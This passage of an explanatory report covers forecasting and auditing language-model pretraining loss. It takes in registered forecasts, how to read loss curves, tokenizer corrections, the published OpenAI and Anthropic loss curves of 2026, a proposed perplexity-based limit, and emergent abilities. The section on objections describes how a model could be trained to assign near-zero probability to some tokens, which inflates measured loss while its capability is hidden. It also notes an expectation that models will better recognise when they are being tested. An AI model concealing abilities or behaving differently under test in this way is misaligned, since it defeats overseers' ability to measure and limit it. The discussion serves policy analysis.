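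His compute guess was probably too low. The research group Epoch AI later estimated GPT-4's compute at about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly four times his figure. A higher guess would have lowered his predicted loss and raised his predicted score, but we can't tell how much of the miss this explains. OpenAI has not confirmed the compute, and it reported GPT-4's loss only on its own code, so nobody outside the company can test the steps of his forecast separately.

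McAleese's forecast was less accurate than OpenAI's appear to have been, but he tried to predict something harder, the overall score on a benchmark for a model he knew almost nothing about. His forecast is better evidence in one respect, because anyone can see what he predicted, confirm that he did so before the score was public, and measure his error.

### The plan to register predictions

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins" and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have published any predictions of this kind for its later models. It may have registered some internally, since the plan did not mention publication, but outsiders could not check those.

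Other leading commercial developers do not appear to have published registered predictions either. Meta released a benchmark forecast for Llama 3, but only together with the result. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the coding-model company Magic, uses dashed lines to extend its loss curves past the largest run. These lines are closer to a prediction because Magic published them before any result at that scale. But Magic did not tie them to a particular future run, so there is no set date for checking them.

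The clearest examples come from Marin, the open project behind the Delphi models. Marin registered a forecast for the final loss of its largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters, and the forecast was within 0.2% of the result. In spring 2026, it registered a forecast of 2.252 for the loss of a model with 129 billion parameters (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The result was within 1% of the forecast (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). This forecast was good but not extremely precise. One percent of that loss is about 0.02, and on the curve in the earlier worked example, a difference of that size corresponded to about a doubling of compute.

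Marin then tried a much larger model, with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) links to a prediction of the model's score on Paloma, posted on the code-hosting site GitHub and based on runs 300 times smaller. Paloma measures how well a model predicts text from many sources, so this is again a forecast of loss, not of what the model can do. Outsiders can obtain Paloma, unlike OpenAI's internal code. The project also streamed the training log live.

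The run took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP (18 trillion tokens at six operations per active parameter per token), roughly a ninth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. It finished pretraining on November 5, 2026, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026).

Even with better record-keeping, the forecast would be hard to disprove. Open Athena planned to keep improving the model during the run, so it called the forecast a lower bound on performance, and only a clearly worse result would count against it. The team did change the mix of training data partway through. If the model beats the forecast, the reason could be the improvements or a forecast that was too pessimistic.

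## What the loss curve of a single run shows

Anyone could watch the loss of Marin's 535-billion-parameter model fall towards the forecast, but such a curve takes some care to read because some of its bends come from changes to the settings or the data rather than from learning. The loss partway through a run is also a poor substitute for the final loss.

### The early fall, the slow middle and the last drop

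A loss curve falls steeply at first. A model with OPEN-1B's vocabulary starts near 11.8 nats per token, and most of the drop comes early, as the model learns which words are common and which tend to follow one another. Meanwhile, the software raises the learning rate to its peak, which took 3,000 of 1.1 million steps for four of the *K2-Horizon* models. The loss then falls slowly through a long middle stretch, where each doubling of the text brings a smaller gain. Nearly every healthy run has both stretches, so their presence alone is little evidence about the final model.

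The next large drop in loss comes when the developer lowers the learning rate. At a high rate, each step moves the weights so far that they overshoot good values, and smaller steps let them settle. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* by cutting the rate from 0.0003 to 0.00009 after 8,000 steps. They compared this run with one that kept the higher rate, at points where the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far was the same in both. The run with the cut had the lower loss, and the difference grew to about 0.09 before levelling off. The model really does improve, but an outsider who sees only the loss could credit the drop to better data.

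Some runs have no such drop. The K2 Team kept the learning rate at its peak throughout pretraining for five of its six models. For the flagship, the team then averaged the weights of four late checkpoints, which has a similar effect to lowering the rate. It lowered the rate itself in mid-training. The last loss in the pretraining log is therefore the loss of one of the four checkpoints, not of the averaged model that went on to the next stage.

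Developers also change the learning rate schedule during a run. For *K2-V2*, the team planned to lower the rate to zero but stopped at 1% of the peak because the loss barely improved below that rate. An auditor should compare the logged learning rate with the planned one, since any forecast made before the run assumed the planned schedule.

### Spikes, restarts and steps

A spike is a sudden jump in the loss. To count spikes consistently, the K2 Team compares the loss at each step, $y_t$, with $m_t$, the median over a trailing window as long as 1% of the run:

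$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t}$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_t$ is the median distance between the losses in that window and their running median, so $z_t$ measures the jump in units of the usual fluctuation. The team flags a spike when $z_t$ exceeds 5.

Narrow loss spikes usually do no lasting harm. In the K2-Horizon flagship, the loss once jumped from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, about 15 times the usual fluctuation, and training continued unaffected. *BioMatrix* (2026), a report on models trained on text and biological sequences, compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike on held-out data and found no meaningful difference. Wide spikes are more worrying, and the K2 Team rolled them back when training K2-V2 because it had seen them sometimes hurt task performance.

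The K2-Horizon flagship had a wide loss spike starting at step 84,114, when the loss climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The run resumed from step 82,001 and passed the same point without spiking. Other spikes recurred after the run resumed. Six attempts from one checkpoint got as far as step 199,540 or so, and five of them spiked at almost the same place. The spikes there stopped after the team went back a further 3,500 steps. Shortly afterwards, the run resumed from a single checkpoint more than forty times. The raw log of such a run has many rows for the same step, so an auditor has to separate the attempts before plotting the loss.

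Sudden steps in a loss curve often come from the data. But when the flagship's loss jumped at its change of data mix, the team had also reset the optimizer and begun a new warmup, so the curve alone doesn't show how much each change contributed. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces 16 regular dips in each phase of a run to duplicated text, which sat at roughly the same position in each of 16 blocks of data. It traces two early spikes to text with very little variety, such as a single repeated token.

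Some changes to the training data don't visibly affect the loss curve. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a rerun of the open model OLMo-2-1B with several experiments inserted into its training data. The loss curve was almost the same as in the original run. A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence that the developer used exactly the declared data. Smoothing the graph makes it less informative still, because it hides narrow spikes and dips. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) includes a more informative, unsmoothed graph that marks each change of data mix and the increase in batch size.

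### Why a halfway loss is not the loss of a shorter run

Many developers lower the learning rate along a cosine curve from its peak to 10% of the peak. For a run of *T* steps, ignoring the warmup, the rate at step *t* is

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\max}\left[0.55 + 0.45\cos\left(\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)\right]$$

Halfway through the run, the learning rate is still 55% of its peak. A run planned to end at that point would have reached 10% of the peak and had the full benefit of the lower rate.

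A simplified version of Luo and colleagues' formula shows what this does to the loss:

$$L = L_0 + A S^{-\alpha} - B\left(1 - \frac{\eta_t}{\eta_{\max}}\right)$$

*S* is the sum of the learning rates so far, scaled so that a full-length run at the peak rate would reach 1. The last term is the gain from lowering the rate, and Luo and colleagues found that this gain is roughly proportional to the reduction. The table uses invented constants: $L_0$ = 2.4, *A* = 0.12, α = 0.5 and *B* = 0.15.

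| Point of measurement | *S* | Learning rate, share of peak | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-length run, halfway | 0.418 | 55% | 2.518 |
| Half-length run, finished | 0.275 | 10% | 2.494 |
| Full-length run, finished | 0.550 | 10% | 2.427 |

The finished short run has the lower loss even though both models have trained on the same amount of text. Treating the long run's halfway loss as the result of a short run would therefore suggest that doubling the training lowered the loss by 0.091, when the true reduction is 0.067. No fixed correction works, because the gap depends on the constants. With *A* at 0.24, the halfway loss would be 0.019 lower than the short run's final loss, since the long run has also had a higher average learning rate.

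This is why scaling laws for final loss need finished runs. To find what the loss would be if training finished at a midpoint, a developer can copy the checkpoint and lower the learning rate in a short side run. An auditor should ask for the logs of any such side runs.

### Forecasts that include the learning rate

Luo and colleagues' full formula predicts the loss at every step from the learning-rate schedule:

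$$L(t) = L_0 + A\,(S_1(t)+S_W)^{-\alpha} - B\sum_{k=1}^{t}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\left[1-\left(C\eta_k^{-\gamma}S_k(t)+1\right)^{-\beta}\right]$$

Here $S_k(t)$ is the sum of the learning rates from step *k* to step *t*, and $S_W$ is the sum during warmup. Each reduction in the learning rate lowers the loss further, by an amount that grows over the following steps and then levels off.

The researchers fitted the seven constants to three runs at each of three model sizes, from 25 million to 400 million parameters. One run kept a constant learning rate, one followed a cosine schedule, and one cut the rate once. They then predicted the loss curves of runs with other schedules, some three times as long. The average error was 0.004 to 0.005, or less than 0.2% of the loss, and the worst errors were 0.4% to 0.7%. Repeat runs that differed only in their random seed varied by about 0.001, so the formula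 came fairly close to the best possible accuracy.

These errors are small, but an auditor usually faces a harder problem. The formula has no term for model size, so the researchers fitted it separately at each size, using complete runs. A frontier developer rarely has several complete runs of its largest model. Before the learning rate comes down in the large run, the losses also contain almost no information about *B*, *C*, β and γ, which determine the final drop in loss.

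### When rescaled curves fall on one another

Another approach takes the shape of the curve from smaller models. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, rescaled each curve so that both the length of the run and the final reducible loss equal 1:

$$\ell(x) = \frac{L(xT) - L_0}{L(T) - L_0}$$

Here *x* is the fraction of the run completed, and $L_0$ is now the estimated irreducible loss. When the developer splits compute optimally between model size and amount of training text, the rescaled curves of different models nearly coincide. The researchers call this collapse.

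The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues explains why, at least for a constant learning rate. Under the best split, the data term at the end of training is always α/β times the model-size term. Calling that ratio *r*, the rescaled curve is

$$\ell(x) = \frac{r x^{-\beta} + 1}{r + 1}$$

Qiu and colleagues found that rescaled loss curves from models of different sizes nearly matched. They tested small models, including transformers of about 10 million to 80 million parameters that predicted chess moves or pixels. The match was even closer with a decaying learning rate. For up to the last half of training, the curves then differed less between model sizes than between repeat runs of the same model. In another test, badly scaled learning rates spoiled the match, even among small models whose final losses were virtually identical.

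Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, extended the finding to language models of up to 3.9 billion parameters. They identified three things that must match across sizes: the learning-rate schedule, the number of training tokens per parameter, and the fraction of the run over which the optimizer in effect averages its updates. That fraction is

$$\tau = \frac{B}{\eta\lambda D}$$

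where *B* is now the batch size in tokens, η the peak learning rate, λ the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) and *D* the total number of training tokens.

Rescaled loss curves from models of different sizes can collapse onto one another, and a departure from the shared curve can expose a fault. In one 1.8-billion-parameter run, the ordinary loss curve revealed a problem only after 90% of training, when the loss rose suddenly. The run's rescaled curve had begun to drift from that of a 500-million-parameter model at about 60%, when the run restarted on a different allocation of machines. The team experimented with batch sizes and traced the drift to a numerical error in the code that computed the loss. After they fixed the code and restarted from before the drift, the new curve followed the smaller model's.

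An auditor could use the same comparison to find changes that a developer had not reported, such as a new data mix or a different batch size. A departure from the shared curve shows when something changed but not why, and the cause may be harmless. In Bergsma and colleagues' longest-trained group, the larger models' training loss drifted below the shared curve late in training, but their held-out loss stayed as expected. The method also needs a small reference run with matching settings. Meta's Llama 2 models had different values of τ and of tokens per parameter, so their curves do not coincide, and this mismatch does not indicate a fault.

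The conditions may be looser in practice. Four K2-Horizon models followed nearly the same rescaled curve on 22 trillion tokens, although the smallest had more than eight times as many tokens per parameter as the 32-billion-parameter one. Every rescaled curve ends at 1 by construction, so only the agreement before the end counts as evidence.

Collapse also makes it possible to forecast the final loss of a partial run, by finding the value that best aligns the partial curve with the reference. Bergsma and colleagues used this to choose the best weight decay after 30% of training for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 10% for a 3.3-billion one, and both choices were almost as good as if they had waited for training to finish. These tests show that the method ranks settings well, but not that its forecasts are accurate, because the ranking would be the same if every forecast were too high by the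 same amount. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) forecasts task accuracy instead, with an average error of 1.99% from the first 20% of a run.

### What outsiders found in published logs

Meta's logbook for OPT-175B is an early example of a real training record. *OPT-175B*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website, uses it to estimate that the job was running between 51.7% and 58.9% of the time. The page also identifies the cloud provider as Microsoft's Azure, because a companion logbook has "azure" in the names of certain tools where this one has "cloud". In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues found that, at a given perplexity, OPT models of all sizes were improving most on similar tokens. They used the models' intermediate checkpoints, which no logbook contains.

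Marin's 32-billion-parameter model has a more detailed public history. According to Marin's retrospective, training went as expected for about 70,000 steps apart from frequent loss spikes, and outsiders following the run disagreed about whether it was doomed. The team tried stricter limits on update size and skipped outlying batches, with little effect. The model card lists the later changes, including a restart, a new optimizer and a different attention design, and links to a public discussion of each. Outsiders can therefore learn that the finished model has a different architecture from the one that produced the first part of the curve, which they could not tell from the losses alone.

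The record still has gaps. The natural comparison for the 32-billion-parameter run is Marin's earlier 8-billion-parameter run, but Marin notes that the two used different data and very different batch sizes. Marin also wrote its account of the earlier run afterwards and warns that it "may contain minor inaccuracies".

K2-Horizon's release is larger, with logs from 58 training runs and 380 checkpoints across the six models. Outsiders can recount the spikes and see which branches the team abandoned. But the chart of the flagship's benchmark scores starts only after 7 trillion tokens, because the team did not measure those benchmarks earlier. For mid-training, the team released the software that generates the data instead of the data, so outsiders can't check which text the model was training on when the loss changed.

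## Comparing pretraining loss between models and developers

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a curve showing how the pretraining loss of their models had fallen over several years. Closed developers had rarely shared such figures. OpenAI also proposed that the leading developers agree on limits to AI development, defined partly by loss. Such limits would require losses to be comparable between companies. They currently aren't, because each company measures loss on its own text and may split that text into tokens differently.

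### What two losses need to have in common

*困惑度，为什么成了衡量RSI进度的“度量衡”？* (2026), a Chinese news column by 字母榜, traces perplexity to a 1977 paper by Frederick Jelinek and three colleagues at IBM, who wanted to measure the difficulty of a speech-recognition task. Loss still depends on the difficulty of the text as well as the quality of the model. Code repeats names and follows strict syntax, so it is usually easier to predict than a novel. A developer that measures loss on code will tend to report a lower figure than one that measures it on fiction, even if their models are equally good.

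Two losses are comparable only if the developers measured them on the same text, in the same unit, and kept that text out of both models' training data. Even then, an average over mixed text can hide differences. If one model has a loss of 0.5 on code and 2.5 on prose, and another has 0.7 and 2.3, both average 1.5 on a test set with equal amounts of each. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark Marin later used for its forecast, therefore measures loss on 546 separate domains of text instead of one large pool.

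Test text that leaks into the training data lowers the loss without making the model any better. If a model with a loss of 0.80 had memorised 5% of the test text, its loss on that part would be close to zero and its average would fall to about 0.76. Even a private codebase may contain copies of public software that the model may have seen in training. A developer that spends years choosing between designs by their loss on the same test set will also gradually fit its models to that text, even without training on it.

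### How the tokenizer changes the figure

Suppose two models each have a loss of 0.175 nats per character on the same 12,000-character file, or 2,100 nats in total. The only difference is that one model's tokenizer averages four characters per token and the other's averages three.

| | Four characters per token | Three characters per token |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Loss per token | 0.70 | 0.525 |
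| Perplexity per token | 2.01 | 1.69 |
| Loss per character | 0.175 | 0.175 |

The second model's loss per token is 25% lower only because its tokens are shorter, which leaves less to guess in each one. The usual correction is to divide the total loss by a quantity that the tokenizer can't change, such as the number of characters or bytes:

$$L_{\text{byte}} = \frac{T}{n}\,L_{\text{token}}$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the text and *n* is the number of bytes. Dividing the result by ln 2 converts it to bits per byte. In plain English text and most code, a character takes one byte, so both models have a loss of about 0.25 bits per byte.

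A developer can make this correction in seconds, but an outsider who has only the loss per token also needs to know how many tokens and bytes the test text contained. Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis* describes how the open project compares its models with other people's. Each model's tokenizer splits the same documents, and the software spreads the loss on each token over the bytes that the token covers. The gap between two models on any slice of the text is the difference in their bits per byte.

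*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* compared 19 models from five families on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, and found that tokenization changed the measured perplexity by up to 21.6%. That corresponds to a loss difference of about 0.2 nats per token, so the gap in the worked example is plausible.

Measuring loss per byte doesn't correct for differences in difficulty between texts or for evaluation text that leaked into the training data. The result also depends on how much preceding text the model is given. A model can predict a line of code better when given the rest of the software project than when given only the current file, because the other files define names and functions that the line may use. Developers would have to agree on such details before anyone could compare their losses per byte.

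### OpenAI's curve and the bend in 2026

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published log-perplexities, or losses, for the company's base models (models before RL) in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wrote that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, analysed the figures within two days in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase. The analysis plots loss against release date and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves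 out an unreleased internal model.

At the earlier rate, the loss fell by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026. At the later rate, the same fall takes a little over five months. But the steeper line covers less than a year of releases, so it depends on only a few models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart, and that the improvement begins with GPT-5.3.

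It is also hard to tell from these rates what caused the improvement. The chart plots loss against date, not compute, so a steeper fall could come from larger training runs, better methods or both. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. An auditor could use that version to check whether the recent models follow the old trend and have lower loss only because they used more compute.

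One commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that the bend is mostly OpenAI catching up. In gw's view, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026. It could then apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing capacity it had not been able to exploit. If so, the rapid fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. METR's two lines fit a one-off burst as well as they fit a lasting acceleration, and telling the two apart will require more models or the compute figures for the existing ones.

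Two broader capability indices stayed on trend when the loss did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a later note in which METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens.

### Could the bend be an artefact?

The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve came from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledged having little held-out data. The small sample affects the trend less than the absolute level of the loss, because every model is measured on the same files. It could still distort the trend if those files happen to resemble the kind of code that newer models train on most.

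Ord also criticised the use of code as the test text. Developers have been training recent models on more code, so the loss on code could fall faster than the loss on other text. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all newer than any of the models' training data, and corrected for their tokenizers. The losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated across models, and his main result hardly changed with the choice of text.

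This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't answer it for OpenAI's models, which Ivanov could not test. Losses on code and prose can be strongly correlated across 19 models even if one company's recent models have improved mainly on code. OpenAI could address the objection by publishing the same 13 models' losses on prose.

Mowshowitz raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for its switch to a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has about twice as large a vocabulary, which generally makes tokens longer and the loss per token higher. If its tokens were 2% longer on this code, a loss of 0.90 would have risen to about 0.92 with no change in the quality of the model, a difference equal to almost a year of progress at the earlier rate. An uncorrected switch would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was, but it could not explain the steep fall in loss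 in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own loss curve two weeks after OpenAI did. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows the two curves side by side, and the loss falls over time in both. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心, Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1, released in 2023, to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the loss drops sharply for the last one.

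Each company measured its models on its own code, so Kaplan says that readers can compare only the slopes of the two curves, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary. But slopes also depend on the tokenizer. If a model improves by 0.01 nats per character, its loss falls by 0.04 per token with the four-character tokenizer in the earlier example and by 0.03 with the three-character one. A fall of 0.156 a year at OpenAI could therefore represent more or less progress than the same fall at Anthropic.

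If each company kept the same tokenizer throughout, the choice of tokenizer doesn't affect when a curve bends or the ratio between the slopes before and after the bend. METR's factor of 7.1 is therefore easier to compare between companies than either of the two slopes used to calculate it. Both companies' curves fall steeply in 2026, which makes a quirk of OpenAI's test files a less likely explanation for the bend in OpenAI's curve. The comparison can't rule out a shared cause, such as more code in the training data, because both companies tested on code.

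### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

Pachocki bases his case for using loss on compression. If a model gives a token probability *p*, a program can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits, so a model with a lower loss can compress text into a smaller file. At 0.25 bits per byte, the file shrinks to about one thirty-second of its original size. He thinks most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from training a very good compressor on a very large body of data. He concludes that a measure based on perplexity could serve as a shared benchmark of general intelligence.

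David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, quotes the central passage of Pachocki's proposal. Developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and commit not to cross the first until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki's example is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and how to challenge the safety arguments for them, by the time anyone first uses them.

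Extrapolating from recent progress, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He says he doesn't know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them today. At the same time, he expects current methods of auditing alignment to work less well, and models to get better at recognising when they are being tested or trained.

This forecast about capabilities is too vague for an auditor to check because it names no task and no score. Mowshowitz quotes a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's vertical axis. That fairly describes the published record, since neither of OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 said which new abilities a given loss would bring. Raschka finds it fascinating that loss still correlates so well with perceived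 performance, but a correlation observed afterwards doesn't let anyone predict what will appear at 0.70.

The window is also so narrow that, at METR's recent rate, OpenAI's loss would cross it in about seven weeks. A limit at 0.70 would therefore need measurements accurate to about 0.01, and small differences in the test set or tokenizer can shift a loss by more than that. The numbers apply only to OpenAI's code and tokenizer, so Anthropic could not tell from its own curve how far it was from the window.

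### Objections to a limit on loss

Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which gives them a lower loss per token. Manheim objects that a limit on loss per token that ignored this difference would bind Anthropic first. Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. The formula above shows that they are right about the adjustment. Manheim also argues that, in fairness, a company that wants a common rule in good faith should not leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting.

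Gaming is harder to fix. Developers normally want their loss to look low, but under a limit they would want it to look high while the model stayed capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that occur in the text. A milder, less conspicuous version would be a model that gave the correct token a probability of one in a billion in 0.5% of cases. Those tokens alone would add about 0.10 to its average loss, enough to offset about eight months of progress at the recent rate.

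An auditor with the loss on every token would notice this trick, because a few tokens would account for a large share of the total. Larsen and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect subtler versions. They suggest that technical auditors read the training code and data, and train the model further to bring out abilities that the developer had hidden. They add that it would sometimes be unclear what counts as gaming, because a company might have good reasons to change its tokenizer or to train for something other than predicting the next token, and either could raise the measured loss. According to oaoage, Kaplan makes a similar objection, that developers can shift the figure by changing how they organise training or format the test.

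In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman also argues that developers could easily raise perplexity while barely harming the capabilities they care about, and he would prefer to cap compute. Manheim replies that most other plausible measures would be easier to game.

Even if developers measured loss honestly, it would miss part of a model's progress. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't affect it. Two models can have nearly the same loss and very different abilities, as GPT-4o and o3 do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's worry that a cap on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of RL, which has alignment problems of its own.

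Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. He measured progress with Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. He fitted a linear formula that predicts his 19 models' scores from base-model loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight reasoning models. The 95% confidence interval for that share is 35% to 75%.

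If the same held for closed models, a cap on loss would slow progress by at most about half. The effect could be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more of their staff and computing power into the later stages. Ivanov is unsure whether the result would hold for closed models under a cap.

Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for further RL to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods during a pause. Those methods could leak to other developers or let a company catch up quickly once the limit was lifted. They still support even a simple version of the proposal, in which companies would train no model with a lower loss for at least a few months, because they think any delay would be useful and later rules could close the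 gaps. However, they prefer other ways of slowing development.

### What a common test set would settle

Pachocki listed the difficulty of comparing companies as one of the challenges for his proposal. Larsen and colleagues think this would be fairly easy to solve, because a third party could build a shared dataset for all the leading developers. They also note that he doesn't say in his post who would judge whether a company had crossed a limit.

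The third party would need text written after every model's training data ends, with copies of older material removed. It would also have to specify how much preceding text each model sees and report loss per byte separately for code and prose. Ivanov could do most of this alone because anyone can download the models he tested. Companies with closed models would have to either give the third party access to their base models or run the test on their own computers. If they ran it themselves, they would see the text, so the third party would need new text for the next round.

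Such a test would show whose base models predict the text better, and how much of the difference in published losses comes from tokenizers. If the companies also submitted older models, the test would show whether OpenAI's bend in 2026 appears on text that OpenAI did not choose, and on prose as well as code. Companies could then agree on a limit in a unit that means the same thing for all of them. The third party would still have to confirm that each company had submitted the base model behind its best system.

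## Why task performance can jump while loss falls smoothly

An auditor could not determine what a model can do from its loss alone, even if every company measured loss on the same text and in the same unit. Loss usually falls smoothly as compute grows, but the score on a particular task can stay flat for a long time and then climb steeply, or get worse before it gets better. Some of these patterns disappear when researchers score the test differently, while others reflect real changes in the model.

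### When every token has to be right

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability *p*, its expected score is *p*¹⁰.

| Probability of each token | Loss per token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |

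The model improves steadily down the table, but its score stays close to zero at first and then rises sharply. Longer answers make the curve steeper. With 100 tokens, a model at 0.95 per token would score 0.6%, and one at 0.99 would score 37%.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) popularized the idea that some abilities appear suddenly. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that such abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models alone. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric. In one of its examples, according to Quanta Magazine, the ability to add improved gradually with model size when measured by how many digits the models got right.

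This explains many reported jumps, and it suggests plotting the logarithm of the score instead. In the ten-token example, the negative logarithm of the score is ten times the loss per token, so it changes as smoothly as the loss does. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast for GPT-4 used the logarithm of the pass rate, which straightens the curve in the same way. But the raw score still matters to a safety auditor, because a cyberattack may achieve nothing if one of its ten commands is wrong.

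### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text. They ran 12 tests on checkpoints saved about every 43 billion tokens. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam test called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. On these, all three models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

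The researchers then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability the model gave to the right option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. Both metrics showed a turning point at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score had been improving before then, but it was no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of the four options 25% on every question.

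The scores in this study stayed flat and then rose gradually, so "jump" is a slight exaggeration, but the start of the rise is nearly as hard to forecast as a jump. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed near chance on the same four tests. A developer with only those models could not have told from the scores when improvement would begin. Nor could it apply this study's loss figure of 2.2 to its own models, because loss depends on the text and the tokenizer.

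Luck can also produce a jump. Before training, software fills the model with random numbers, and a setting called the seed determines which ones. Training large models from scratch many times was too expensive for Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), so in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* they took a finished model with 500 million parameters and reset its last attention layer and its output layer. They then trained it further on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions, and repeated this with 80 seeds. One group of runs scored close to 0% because the models had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other group scored 25% or more.

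The split remained when the researchers measured loss on the MMLU answers instead of accuracy, so the scoring rule did not cause it. But loss on the training text formed a single smooth cluster. Near such a threshold, two models with the same size, data and training loss can therefore have different abilities. If a developer trains one model per size, it may see a jump only because one run fell into the lower group and the next into the upper one. In a separate experiment on adding long numbers, with 200 seeds at each size, the share of successful runs rose mostly gradually. The best possible forecast for a single run near the threshold would then be a probability of success. The problem may fade at larger sizes, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around chance or better on the same data mix.

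Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied changes inside Pythia, a family of small open models, using published checkpoints from ten seeds at each of five sizes. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the right next number stayed very small, then rose abruptly between two neighbouring checkpoints. The rise came earlier on average in larger models and never came in some of the smallest. It coincided with a change in several attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier tokens to use. Copying the new attention patterns into the checkpoint from just before the rise recovered most of the gain. This is good evidence that the model had learned something new, at least on simple tasks.

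The same study suggests why such changes don't show in the overall loss. In an artificial task with only 16 output bits, the total loss fell in visible steps, one for each part of the rule that the model learned. A language model learns a vast number of things at different times, and each affects only a few tokens, so the steps probably blend into a smooth curve.

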